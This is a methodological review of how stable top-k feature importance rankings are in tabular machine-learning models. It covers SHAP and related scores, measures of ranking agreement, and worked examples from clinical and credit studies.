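# Stability of top-k feature rankings across network architectures, model families and training splits in tabular prediction

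## How a model's features are scored and ranked

Tabular prediction means estimating one column of a data table, the outcome, from the other columns, called features. After training a model, an analyst can give each feature an importance score, which measures how much the model relies on that feature. Sorting the features by score produces a ranking, and the k highest-scoring features form the top-k list. Researchers in medicine, lending and genetics use these lists to explain predictions, and often to draw conclusions about what drives the outcome. A ranking is stable if roughly the same features rank highest when the analyst repeats the scoring, retrains the model or switches to another model of similar accuracy.

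In a typical study, *Prediction of Early Hospital Admission (≤24 Hours) After Stroke Using Machine Learning*, Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2026) used the records of 1,327 stroke patients from six Chinese hospitals to train and test six kinds of model. The models predicted which patients had reached hospital within 24 hours of their first symptoms. The researchers trained them on 57 features for each of the 821 patients admitted from 2019 to 2022, and tested them on 506 later patients. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a type of neural network, did best, with an AUC of 0.90 on the later patients. This means that it would score a randomly chosen early arrival above a randomly chosen late one 90% of the time. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

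The paper then ranked the network's features with a method called SHAP. On the training patients, the top five were smoking, stroke type, age, liver dysfunction and hypertension at admission. On the later patients, they were hypertension at admission, diabetes, a history of hypertension, stroke type and cognitive impairment. Only hypertension at admission and stroke type appear in both lists, although the network was the same. In its discussion, the paper interpreted the second list as a clue about patients' behaviour, suggesting that acute physiological abnormalities "may function as immediate triggers" for calling an ambulance.

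### Linear models, tree ensembles and neural networks

A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Logistic regression, the version for yes-or-no outcomes, then converts the sum into a probability. With 57 features, it has 57 weights and a constant. If the features share a scale, each weight shows how the model uses that feature.

A decision tree sorts rows through a series of splits, such as age above or below 65, and gives the same prediction to every row in the same final group. Tree ensembles combine many trees. A random forest grows each tree on a random resample of the rows and averages their predictions; Zeng and colleagues used 100 trees. Gradient boosting grows trees one after another, fitting each new tree to the errors that remain.

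An MLP passes the features through layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a nonlinear function to it, often one that keeps positive sums and sets negative ones to zero. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, and their number and sizes largely define the network's architecture. The stroke network had two hidden layers, of 256 and 128 units, with roughly 48,000 adjustable numbers for 821 patients. Training starts these numbers at random values and changes them in small steps to reduce the error. Smoking feeds into all 256 units of the first hidden layer, so no single weight captures its effect. The analyst therefore has to score features by measuring how the predictions or errors change when the inputs change.

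### Four importance scores

Permutation importance measures how much a finished model's error grows when one column stops carrying information. The analyst records the error on a set of rows, shuffles one feature's values among those rows while leaving the other columns alone, and records the error again. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Assisted Modeling of Malachite Green Adsorption onto SBA-15–Zn–Fe Composite* applies this to an MLP with five inputs that predicts how much dye remains in solution, using rows held out from training and repeating each shuffle. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, write the result as a ratio, which they call model reliance:

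$$MR_j(f) = \frac{\text{error of } f \text{ with feature } j \text{ shuffled}}{\text{error of } f \text{ on the intact data}}$$

A feature can be scored by dividing the model's error without the feature by its error with it. A ratio of 1 means that the model's accuracy does not depend on the feature, and a ratio of 2 means that the error doubles without the feature. Some analysts use the difference between the two errors instead.

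Leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO ("covariate" is another word for feature), requires a second round of training. The analyst deletes the column, trains again on what remains and compares the errors of the two models. For squared error, Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, define the quantity that LOCO estimates as

$$\psi_j = \mathbb{E}\big[(Y-\mu_{-j}(X))^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(Y-\mu(X))^2\big]$$

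where $\mu$ is the best possible prediction of the outcome $Y$ from all the features and $\mu_{-j}$ the best possible without feature $j$. Since two models enter the comparison, as Fisher and colleagues point out, LOCO does not measure how much either of them relies on the feature. It measures how much the training procedure needs it.

Permutation importance and LOCO can score features very differently when the features overlap. Suppose a table holds patients' height twice, in inches and in centimetres, and a trained model uses only the inches. Shuffling the inches makes its predictions much worse, while shuffling the centimetres changes nothing, so permutation importance scores the inches far higher. LOCO gives both columns zero, because a model retrained without one can get the same information from the other.

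SHAP works on one prediction at a time. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took over the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The players are now the features, and the payoff is the gap between the model's prediction for one row and its average prediction. Let $v(S)$ be the model's expected output when only the features in the set $S$ are known. With $M$ features in all, the SHAP value of feature $i$ is

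$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big(v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big)$$

The formula adds the features in every possible order, notes how far the expected output moves when feature $i$ joins, and averages those movements. With two features there are only two orders, and it shrinks to

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(v(\{1\})-v(\emptyset)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(v(\{1,2\})-v(\{2\})\big)$$

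An invented model predicts a risk of 10% for a patient who neither smokes nor has hypertension, 20% for hypertension alone, 30% for smoking alone and 60% for both. The patient with neither condition is the baseline, so a feature treated as unknown is set to absent. For a patient with both conditions, smoking adds 20 points if it is introduced first and 40 if it is introduced second, so its SHAP value is the average, 30. Hypertension adds 10 or 30 points, which average to 20. The two values add up to 50 points, the difference between the patient's predicted risk of 60% and the baseline of 10%. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy.

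In practice, the analyst fills in unknown features from a sample of background rows, and the choice of background can reverse the ranking. If the reference patient in the example is a smoker without hypertension, smoking explains none of the same 60% prediction and hypertension explains all 30 points of the gap. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the background distribution as part of what SHAP measures, not only as a source of numerical error.

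Gradient scores use the slope of the model's output as one feature changes slightly. They suit neural networks; the output of a tree ensemble moves in steps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. Even for networks the plain slope can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-feature network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, although the feature accounts for the whole output. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the slopes along a straight line from a baseline row $x'$ to the actual row $x$:

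$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

These scores also add up to the difference between the two predictions, but they can divide it differently from Shapley values. For a model that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and a row of (1, 3), integrated gradients assign the whole difference to the first feature, while Shapley values split it equally between the two. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one answer over the other "somewhat subjective". GradientExplainer, the routine behind the stroke ranking, combines the two methods. It estimates SHAP values by averaging gradients taken between each patient and a set of background patients, here the first 200 in the training set.

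In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) surveyed 105 works on scoring features for single predictions and concluded that all the methods rely on assumptions. Each method depends on a choice, often unstated, of what it means for a feature to be absent and what the prediction is compared with.

### From single rows to a top-k list

SHAP values and integrated gradients are local scores, computed for one row at a time. Permutation importance and LOCO are global because they summarise error over many rows. To turn local scores into a global ranking, analysts usually rank features by their mean absolute score over the rows, such as the mean absolute SHAP value. If the signs were kept, a feature that raises some predictions and lowers others would have positive and negative scores that cancel out in the average.

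The average depends on who is in the table. Here are the SHAP values, in percentage points, for the invented risk model with the healthy non-smoker as reference:

| Patient | Predicted risk | Smoking | Hypertension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Hypertension only | 20% | 0 | 10 |
| Smoking only | 30% | 20 | 0 |
| Both | 60% | 30 | 20 |

In a group of ten patients where three smoke and have hypertension, three only smoke and four only have hypertension, smoking averages 15 points and hypertension 10. If instead one has both, one only smokes and eight only have hypertension, smoking falls to 5 while hypertension stays at 10. Hypertension now ranks above smoking, even though the model is the same. A similar change in the mix of patients probably contributed to the change in rankings in the stroke study, where Zeng and colleagues found that the share of patients with hypertension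 at admission had shifted by 12.4 percentage points between the two periods, and the share with liver dysfunction by 5.3.

A top-k list omits the features' scores, so readers can't tell whether the fifth-ranked feature scored far above the sixth or only slightly above it.

### What can change the list

Even after the table and the scoring method are settled, several decisions can affect the published list. One is the scoring run, since SHAP software usually works from a random sample. Hwang and colleagues show two runs on the same trained network, for the same refused loan applicant, that share none of their top three features. The first run ranked credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest, while the second ranked savings, checking account status and credit history highest.

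Training adds more sources of variation to the ranking. The training seed sets a network's random starting weights and the order in which it processes the rows. Hwang and colleagues vary this seed separately from the scoring seed, a distinction that is lost when a methods section lists only one random seed. The training split determines which rows the model learns from, and the architecture determines which functions it can fit.

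The last choice is the model family, which can be linear, tree-based or neural. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Development and evaluation of clinical pregnancy prediction models for intrauterine insemination*, trained a random forest and an MLP on the same 957 treatment cycles and obtained mean AUCs of 0.549 and 0.547. The cause of infertility and the woman's age ranked highest in the MLP, while the hormone estradiol ranked first in the random forest, followed by the count of early-stage follicles. This is weak evidence that the model family affects the ranking, because both models barely beat chance and the study used a different SHAP routine for each. It does show that accuracy gives little guidance about which ranking to report.

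Statisticians have a name for the collection of models among which accuracy cannot decide. The Rashomon set, after Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses describe the same event differently, contains every model in a chosen class $\mathcal{F}$ whose error comes close to the best:

$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon) = \{f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \epsilon\}$$

Here $L$ is the error, $f^*$ the best model and $\epsilon$ the tolerance. Fisher and colleagues use this additive form but replace $f^*$ with a reference model fixed in advance. *Variable Importance Clouds* (Dong and Rudin, 2020) uses a proportional tolerance, $L(f) \le (1+\epsilon)L(f^*)$. If the best error is 0.20 and $\epsilon$ is 0.05, the additive rule allows errors up to 0.25 and the proportional rule only up to 0.21, so a statement about "all good models" should state the tolerance used. The class may include more than one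 model family, such as all linear models and all small decision trees.

Published rankings usually come from one model in such a set. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Construction and Validation of a 90-Day Mortality Risk Prediction Model*, compared eight types of model on 593 stroke patients. Logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.87 and the MLP 0.85. The MLP did best on later patients, with an AUC of 0.77, so they ranked only its features and named five of the eight as the "primary predictors" of death. Dong and Rudin's objection applies here because another equally accurate model might not use one of those features at all.

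### What the model relies on and what the data show

An importance ranking can describe how much a particular trained model relies on each feature, or how informative each feature is about the outcome in the process that generated the data, whichever model was trained. Verdinelli and Wasserman call the first algorithmic importance and the second population importance. They distinguish both from causal importance, a more demanding notion that concerns how the outcome would have changed if the feature had been different.

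Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) found in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the better way to compute SHAP values depends on the analyst's question. The interventional version fills in unknown features without regard to the known ones. The observational version fills them in with values that are likely given the known ones, and so spreads credit among correlated features. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input, so the interventional version gave it no credit, but the observational version gave it some because it correlates with features the model used. That credit is wrong as a description of the model, but it may be informative about the data.

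Two further experiments in the same paper support this. For a model of loan defaults, Chen and colleagues reset each applicant's highest-ranked features to their average values, and the predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking than the observational one. For gene discovery, they took real expression data on 1,000 genes and simulated a drug response from 40 of them, so they knew which genes mattered. They fitted a lasso, a linear model whose training penalty sets many weights to zero. Here the observational ranking recovered more of the 40 true genes at each position in the list than the interventional one, because the lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others.

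A ranking can therefore describe the model correctly but mislead about the outcome. For example, smoking was among the leading features on the stroke study's training patients. Zeng and colleagues report baseline smoking status for only 246 of the 696 patients who arrived early, compared with 500 of the 631 who arrived late, and they filled gaps in their data with values from similar patients. The network may well have relied heavily on smoking status, but part of the pattern it found could reflect which patients' smoking histories the hospitals had recorded.

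## Measuring whether two top-k lists agree

Two trained models can produce almost the same importance scores but different top-k lists, or select the same top-k features in a different order. *Stability of feature selection algorithms* (Kalousis, Prados and Hilario, 2006), an early study of the problem, therefore treated scores, rankings and selected sets separately. A study that reports "stable" rankings may have measured only one of the three.

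Suppose two models rank the same 20 features, and the second ranking differs from the first only in that the features at ranks 4 and 5 have swapped places with those at ranks 6 and 7. Whether the models agree depends on the measure.

### Shared features and Jaccard similarity

The simplest measure counts the features that both lists contain. In the example, the two top-5 lists share three. Top-k Jaccard similarity divides the number of shared features, $m$, by the number of features that appear in either list:

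$$J = \frac{m}{2k-m}$$

Here it equals 3/7, or 0.43. That may look as if fewer than half of the features survived, although three out of five did. Solving the formula for $m$ recovers the count:

$$m = \frac{2kJ}{1+J}$$

Two top-5 lists that share four, three, two or one features have Jaccard similarities of 0.67, 0.43, 0.25 and 0.11 respectively. The two lists in the stroke study by Zeng and colleagues share two features, so their similarity is 0.25. Converting a Jaccard value back to a number of shared features is exact for one pair of lists, but converting an average Jaccard value can overstate the average overlap. For example, if half of all pairs share five features and the other half share one, the mean Jaccard similarity is 0.56. This converts to 3.6 shared features, but the true average is 3.

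Jaccard similarity does not depend on the order within the lists, so reversing the top five leaves it at 1. It also does not depend on how far a feature falls, so a drop from rank 5 to rank 6 lowers the similarity as much as a drop from rank 5 to rank 20.

### Correlation between complete rankings

Spearman correlation compares the positions of all $d$ features. If $\delta_i$ is the number of places that feature $i$ moves, and there are no ties, then

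$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i \delta_i^2}{d(d^2-1)}$$

In the example, four features move two places each, so the squared moves add up to 16 and the correlation is 0.988. A paper could truthfully report this near-perfect correlation even though two of its five "key features" had changed.

The more features a table has, the less Spearman correlation drops when a different feature takes first place. Lombardo (2025), in *Standardization of Weighted Ranking Correlation Coefficients*, moved the last film in a ranking of more than 1,300 to first place, and the Spearman correlation with the original ranking was still 0.996. The same move in a ranking of 20 features would reduce it to 0.71.

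Kendall's tau looks at pairs of features instead. It subtracts the number of pairs that the two rankings put in opposite orders, $D$, from the number they put in the same order, $C$, and divides by the total number of pairs:

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{d(d-1)/2}$$

Four of the 190 pairs change order in the example, so tau is 0.958. Like Spearman correlation, tau gives the same weight to changes at the top and at the bottom of the ranking.

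Equal weighting can also understate how well two rankings agree at the top. Vigna (2014), in *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties*, ranked about four million Wikipedia pages by the number of links pointing to them and by PageRank, a score that also considers where the links come from. The two rankings shared 18 of their top 20 pages, but tau was 0.75. Among pages with one or two incoming links it was 0.31, so noise at the bottom had pulled the overall figure down. Two other scores had a tau of 0.92 but no top-20 pages in common. A table with thousands of genes could produce the same pattern, since most of the genes may have importance scores close to zero.

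### Giving the top more weight

Vigna's remedy is to weight each pair of items by $1/i + 1/j$, where $i$ and $j$ are their ranks. Vigna computes the weighted tau once with the ranks from each list and averages the two results. On the Wikipedia data, the weighted tau rose to 0.95 for the two rankings with similar top pages and fell to 0.28 for the two with no top pages in common. Claborne, Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics*, used a weighted tau to compare SHAP rankings of proteins and metabolites across neural networks.

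The choice of weights can determine the result. When Vigna made the weights decline more slowly, the results were almost the same as for ordinary tau. When they declined with the square of the rank, every pair of rankings reached 1.00 except those involving the one score with erratic top pages.

Some weighted measures also do not average zero for random rankings. Spearman correlation and unweighted tau do, but Lombardo found a weighted tau of −27.5% between the film ranking and a random one. This version combined weights from both rankings, so the weights depended on how the rankings differed. Lombardo's correction changed the value to 0.1%. Vigna's version avoids the problem when there are no ties, because it takes the weights from one ranking at a time.

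Rank-biased overlap takes a different approach. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A similarity measure for indefinite rankings*, designed it for incomplete lists that may share only some of their items, such as the results of two search engines. It computes the overlap at every depth and averages the results, with less weight on greater depths. If $A_\ell$ is the share of the top $\ell$ features that the two rankings have in common, then

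$$RBO = (1-p)\sum_{\ell=1}^{\infty} p^{\,\ell-1}A_\ell$$

The persistence parameter $p$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weights decline. A small $p$ puts nearly all the weight on the first few places. Hwang and colleagues adapt the formula to complete rankings of $d$ features and set $p = 1 - 1/d$, which gives 0.95 for 20 features.

With that setting, the example has a rank-biased overlap of 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two complete rankings must eventually overlap because both contain every feature, so even random rankings of 20 features average 0.64. A score of 0.7 would therefore be poor agreement.

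The table below compares the measures when the same kind of exchange happens in three different places.

| Measure | Ranks 1–2 exchanged with 3–4 | Ranks 4–5 exchanged with 6–7 | Ranks 17–18 exchanged with 19–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-5 Jaccard | 1 | 0.43 | 1 |
| Spearman | 0.988 | 0.988 | 0.988 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.958 | 0.958 | 0.958 |
| Weighted tau | 0.878 | 0.956 | 0.987 |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.95 | 0.887 | 0.967 | 0.995 |

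Top-weighted measures fall when the leading features change places, but they barely change when two features swap across the cut-off, because their weights decline smoothly with no jump at rank 5. No value of $p$ brings the rank-biased overlap in the middle column below 0.93. A high top-weighted score therefore does not show that the published list has the same members. In a freight study of several models, rank correlation and top-k overlap put the models in different orders.

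Ties also need a rule. A lasso can leave many features tied at a score of zero, and software may then sort them by column order. Since that order is the same in both runs, the rankings look more alike than they are. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, showed this inflation with search results, where ties are usually broken by document number. One of their alternatives averages the overlap across all possible orders of the tied items.

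### How often two features change places

A claim such as "smoking matters more than hypertension" concerns a single pair of features. Let $p$ now be the probability that a newly trained model ranks smoking higher. The flip rate, the probability that two separately trained models disagree about the pair, is

$$2p(1-p)$$

The flip rate has a maximum of 50%, when $p$ is one half. A flip rate of 50% therefore means that both orders are equally likely, not that the order is half reliable.

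*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) uses this definition in some places and the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$ in others. The two definitions agree at 0% and 50% but differ in between. If 90% of models rank smoking higher, two models disagree 18% of the time, while the other definition gives 10%. A rule that calls feature pairs unstable above 10% would therefore call this pair unstable only under the first definition.

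The flip rate averaged over all pairs of features equals $(1-\bar\tau)/2$, where $\bar\tau$ is the average Kendall's tau between models. It therefore shares a weakness with tau, because the average can be low even when models order the two leading features almost at random. Counting unstable pairs has the opposite problem, because the count can be high even though many of the pairs may involve features that no one would report.

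### Correcting for chance

Two lists can overlap without the models having found anything in common. If both lists contain $k$ features drawn at random from $d$, each feature in the first list has a chance of $k/d$ of being in the second. The expected overlap is therefore

$$k \times \frac{k}{d} = \frac{k^2}{d}$$

For top-5 lists from 20 features this is 1.25. Sharing three or more happens by chance about 7% of the time.

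Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, subtracts this expected overlap from the observed one and divides by the largest improvement on chance that was possible:

$$I = \frac{m - k^2/d}{k - k^2/d}$$

In the example, $I = (3-1.25)/(5-1.25) = 0.467$. Identical lists score 1 and random lists score 0 on average. The score depends on the number of features in the table, as it should. Three shared features out of five would score 0.60 in a table with 1,000 features and −0.07, slightly worse than chance, in a table with eight. Jaccard similarity is 0.43 in all three cases.

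Correcting for chance matters most when $k$ is large relative to $d$. In an example by Kuncheva, two runs rank ten features, and their top-9 lists share eight. Jaccard similarity is 0.8, while Kuncheva's index is −0.11, because any two top-9 lists from ten features must share at least eight, so this is the lowest possible overlap.

Comparisons across datasets have the same problem. Hwang and colleagues report top-3 Jaccard distances for a diabetes table with eight features and a credit table with 16. Two random top-3 lists would share 1.1 features on average in the diabetes table and 0.6 in the credit table. Hwang and colleagues compare their results with randomised reference rankings instead of using Kuncheva's index.

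Agreement above chance is still easy to reach, because the correction assumes that every feature is equally likely to be picked. Real tables often contain a few strong predictors that almost any model will find and several weak ones that could fill the remaining places. Two top-5 lists that share three strong predictors can score well above zero even if their other two picks are arbitrary.

### Comparing many lists of different sizes

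Kuncheva's index compares two lists of equal length. For more than two runs, Kuncheva averages the index over all pairs of lists. But some methods do not fix the number of features in advance. A lasso may keep six features in one run and nine in the next, and an analyst may report every feature whose score exceeds a threshold.

Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, set out five properties that a stability measure should have:

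1. It works for any collection of lists, including lists of different lengths.
2. It falls whenever the selection of individual features becomes more variable.
3. Its limits do not depend on the number of features in the table or in the lists.
4. It reaches its maximum if all the lists are identical, and only then.
5. Its expected value for random selection is constant, which they set at zero.

One study checked 15 published measures for five properties and found that none had all five. Jaccard similarity lacks only the correction for chance, and Kuncheva's index fails only when list lengths vary. The study also warns that, with so many measures available, researchers may choose the one that makes their method look most stable.

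Their own measure starts from how often each feature is selected. Let $\hat p_f$ be the share of the $M$ lists that contain feature $f$, and $\bar k$ the average list length. Then

$$\hat\Phi = 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_f s_f^2}{\frac{\bar k}{d}\left(1-\frac{\bar k}{d}\right)}, \qquad s_f^2 = \frac{M}{M-1}\,\hat p_f(1-\hat p_f)$$

The variance $s_f^2$ is zero for a feature that appears in every list or in none, and largest for one that appears in half of them. The denominator is the average variance that random selection would produce. In the 20-feature example, four features appear in only one of the two lists, and each has a variance of 0.5. The average variance over all features is 0.1, and random selection would give 0.1875, so $\hat\Phi = 1 - 0.1/0.1875 = 0.467$. This matches Kuncheva's index, as it always does when the lists have equal length.

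The measure also handles lists of different lengths. For example, if three runs select {age, smoking}, {age, smoking, diabetes} and {age} from ten features, age adds no variance, smoking and diabetes add one third each, and the result is 0.58.

Nogueira and colleagues prove that $\hat\Phi$ equals Fleiss' kappa, a statistic for agreement among raters, if each run is treated as a rater who marks every feature "in" or "out". They use this equivalence to derive approximate confidence intervals and to borrow a scale on which values below 0.40 are poor and values above 0.75 are excellent. The scale is a convention, and the intervals assume that the lists are independent draws. Five runs yield ten pairwise comparisons, but, as Hwang and colleagues note, these are not independent observations, because each run appears in four of them.

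A perfect score does not mean that a list is correct, since a procedure that always returned the first five columns of the table would score 1. $\hat\Phi$ also does not account for similarity between features. If one run selects height in inches and the next selects height in centimetres, the measure counts this as a full disagreement. *On the Stability of Feature Selection in the Presence of Feature Correlations* (Sechidis, Papangelou and colleagues, 2019) addresses this problem.

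### How the choice of k affects the result

In the 20-feature example, Jaccard similarity is 1 for the top three features, 0.60 for the top four, 0.43 for the top five, 0.71 for the top six and 1 again for the top seven. These values all come from the same pair of rankings, so an analyst who chose $k$ after seeing them could report perfect stability or serious instability.

Tiny changes in the scores can also change the list. Suppose features 4 to 7 score 0.101, 0.100, 0.099 and 0.098 in the first model, and 0.099, 0.098, 0.101 and 0.100 in the second. No score has moved by more than 0.002, but two of the top five features have changed. Hwang and colleagues similarly point out that the distance between two sets of SHAP values can be small even when the leading features differ.

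A feature is more likely to keep its rank when the gap between its score and its neighbour's is large relative to how much that gap varies from model to model. If the gap is normally distributed with mean $\Delta$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the feature that is less important on average ranks higher with probability $\Phi(-\Delta/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This probability is 50% when the mean gap is zero, 16% when it is one standard deviation and 2% when it is two.

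Caraker and colleagues tested this formula on 1,325 pairs of correlated features from six datasets. For gaps between half a standard deviation and one, the predicted and observed rates of order change were both 23%. For smaller gaps, the formula predicted 40% but the observed rate was 18%, so near-equal scores are a sign that the order may change, but not proof that it will. In their breast cancer models, two tumour cell measurements with a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance changed order 48% of the time. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, changed order only 2% of the time.

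A cut-off is safest where the scores drop sharply. A fixed $k$, such as five or ten, may fall in the middle of a group of features with nearly equal scores. *Assumption-free stability for ranking problems* (2025) proposes an "inflated" top-k list, which can include more than $k$ features when the scores near the cut-off are too close. No rule with the same stability guarantee returns exactly $k$ features more often. If the list must have a fixed length, reporting agreement for several values of $k$ at least shows whether the result depends on the cut-off.

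### Which measure suits which claim

The relevant evidence for a claim that a particular set of features drives an outcome is the overlap between top-k lists at the published $k$. The number of shared features is the easiest measure to interpret, and Kuncheva's index or $\hat\Phi$ also accounts for the overlap expected by chance. Even a high Spearman correlation cannot support such a claim.

To support a claim about the single most important feature, an analyst need only report the share of models that rank it first. The flip rate for a pair of features directly tests a claim that one outranks the other. Rank-biased overlap and weighted tau suit the broader claim that the top of a ranking stays much the same, provided the analyst states the weights and the score expected from random rankings.

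Spearman correlation and Kendall's tau are appropriate when the whole ranking matters, for example when testing whether a faster scoring method reproduces the order from a slower one. To claim that a feature can be dropped, an analyst needs to know how often it enters the top-k list across many models, because a feature missing from one top-5 list may simply have ranked sixth.

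## How the ranking changes when the model stays the same

Scoring software can produce two different top-k lists for the same trained network. Before attributing a changed list to a new architecture, an analyst needs to know how much the list changes when only the scoring differs. Most of the evidence concerns SHAP, whose usual estimators rely on random samples.

### How Kernel SHAP estimates the scores

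Exact SHAP values require the model's expected output for every subset of features. A table with 16 features has 65,536 subsets, and the calculation starts again for every row. Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose estimator that Lundberg and Lee introduced, saves time by sampling. For one patient, it works as follows:

1. The software draws a subset $S$ of features to treat as known.
2. It keeps the patient's values for those features and copies the other values from a background row, usually another patient in the training data. It does this for each of $K$ background rows.
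3. It runs the model on the resulting $K$ artificial patients and averages the predictions. This average is the estimate of $v(S)$.
4. After many subsets, it fits a weighted linear regression that predicts $v(S)$ from the features that $S$ contains. The coefficients are the estimated SHAP values.

With $d$ features, the regression gives each subset the weight

$$w(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

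Very small and very large subsets get the most weight because they show most directly what one feature adds. With ten features, a subset of one has 70 times the weight of a subset of five. If the software uses every subset, the regression gives the exact Shapley values for the chosen background.

Trying only some of the feature subsets can introduce error. This matters most when features interact. In a purely additive model, a feature adds the same amount to any subset, so the choice of subsets makes little difference. Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues (2021) suggest this in *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* as a reason why the choice of samples may matter less for some simple MLPs.

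The background rows are another source of error. Suppose the invented risk model is applied again to a patient who smokes and has hypertension, but the background is 100 other patients, 40 of whom have hypertension. When only smoking is known, the average prediction is 42%. When only hypertension is known, it is 40% if 50 of the background patients smoke and 44% if 60 do. With two features, the gap between their SHAP values equals the gap between these averages, so smoking leads by 2 points when the background has 50 smokers and hypertension leads by 2 points when it has 60. If 55% of all patients smoke, random samples of 100 will often contain as few as 50 or as many as 60 smokers.

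### Separating scoring noise from training noise

Hwang and colleagues measured both kinds of noise on four tables. They trained decision trees, random forests, gradient-boosted trees, MLPs and FT-Transformers (neural networks for tables that use attention, as language models do). They used one seed for training and another for choosing 100 background rows. To measure scoring noise, they kept the trained model and scored each test row five times with different backgrounds, which gives ten pairs of runs per row.

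These are the results for the FT-Transformer with randomly drawn background rows:

| Dataset | Rows | Features | Pairs of runs with different top-3 sets | Pairs with different leading features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% | 5.9% |
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% | 4.4% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% | – |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% | 42.9% |

On Give Me Some Credit, a dataset for predicting serious late payment, the five runs disagreed about the most important feature for 68% of borrowers. Features trading places around rank 3 cannot explain this disagreement. On German Credit, longer lists were less stable. Averaged over four ways of choosing the background, the set of top two features changed in 14% of pairs, and the set of top five changed in 46%.

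Hwang and colleagues present the top-3 figures as the share of pairs that differ by more than a randomised reference. To build the reference, they simulated pairs of rankings by randomly disturbing a common order, averaged the Jaccard distance (one minus the similarity) between them, and used the lowest average across several settings as the threshold, which was 0.298 for German Credit. Replacing a single feature in a top-3 list already gives a distance of 0.5, so any change of membership passes the threshold. The percentages are therefore the share of pairs whose top-3 lists contain different features.

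In contrast, the share of pairs whose SHAP values were farther apart than the reference, measured by straight-line distance, rounded to 0% for every dataset and model. This is weak evidence of stability because the list can change even when the distance is small, as the earlier example of nearly tied scores showed, and because the reference was lenient. The reference spreads a total importance of 0.4 at random over the features, regardless of the row. For ten features, the formula gives a threshold of about 0.125. Only 6.7% of borrowers in Give Me Some Credit fall seriously behind, so most predicted risks and SHAP values are probably too small to differ by that much.

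An explanation can be unstable even when the prediction is confident. The network gave the refused loan applicant from the earlier example a 94% probability of being a bad risk. Over five runs, credit amount ranked anywhere from first to sixth and credit history from third to eleventh, and no feature reached the top three more than three times. But this applicant was an extreme case. For the median applicant, three features reached the top three in at least four of the five runs.

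Rankings may be less stable on tables with many features. On a heart-rhythm table with 278 features and 420 patients, Hwang and colleagues found that the top feature differed in 34% to 38% of pairs and the top-3 set differed in 78% to 84%. They limited each explanation to ten nonzero features, so the result reflects that limit as well as the size of the table.

### More background rows, or better ones

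For Give Me Some Credit, the subset budget of 1,024 was enough to cover every subset of the ten features, so the instability should come almost entirely from the background rows. With 1,600 background rows instead of 100, the share of pairs with different top-3 sets fell from 49% to 19%.

The smaller tables separately show the error from sampling background rows and the error from sampling feature subsets. On Diabetes, Kernel SHAP can use all 256 subsets and all 313 training rows, and disagreement then rounds to zero. On German Credit, 9% to 13% of the neural networks' top-3 sets still changed when the whole training set was the background, because Kernel SHAP used only 1,024 of the 65,536 subsets. Hwang and colleagues could not fully control the seed that draws these subsets, so their German Credit results mix the two kinds of error.

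Larger backgrounds take more computing time. With 100 background rows, scoring the 9,000 test borrowers once took about 24 hours on a data-centre graphics processor. A method called Compress Then Explain instead chooses the 100 rows so that together they resemble the full training data. It reduced changes in the leading feature from 42.9% to 32.0% of pairs on Give Me Some Credit, but slightly increased them on Diabetes and German Credit.

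K-means clustering, which sorts the training rows into 100 groups and uses the groups' centres as background rows, made the scores much more repeatable. However, a centre can combine values that no real borrower has, so the model's average prediction over the centres can differ from its average over real borrowers. For the decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top-3 set from k-means differed from the set from the full training background in 89% of comparisons, against 6% for randomly drawn rows. An analyst who checked only repeatability would miss this difference and choose k-means.

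### When training matters more than scoring

Hwang and colleagues also changed the training seed while keeping the scoring settings fixed. On Diabetes and German Credit, retraining usually changed the explanations more than rescoring did, though not for every model. On the two large datasets, rescoring changed the explanations more than retraining did. A likely reason is that models trained on less data differ more from one seed to the next.

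This is a pattern across four tables, with no formal test of which source is larger. It also depends on the background size. A background of 100 rows is almost a third of the Diabetes training data but only 0.3% of Give Me Some Credit's. A larger background would reduce the scoring noise without affecting the training noise, so an architecture comparison on a large table can contain a lot of scoring noise if it uses a small background.

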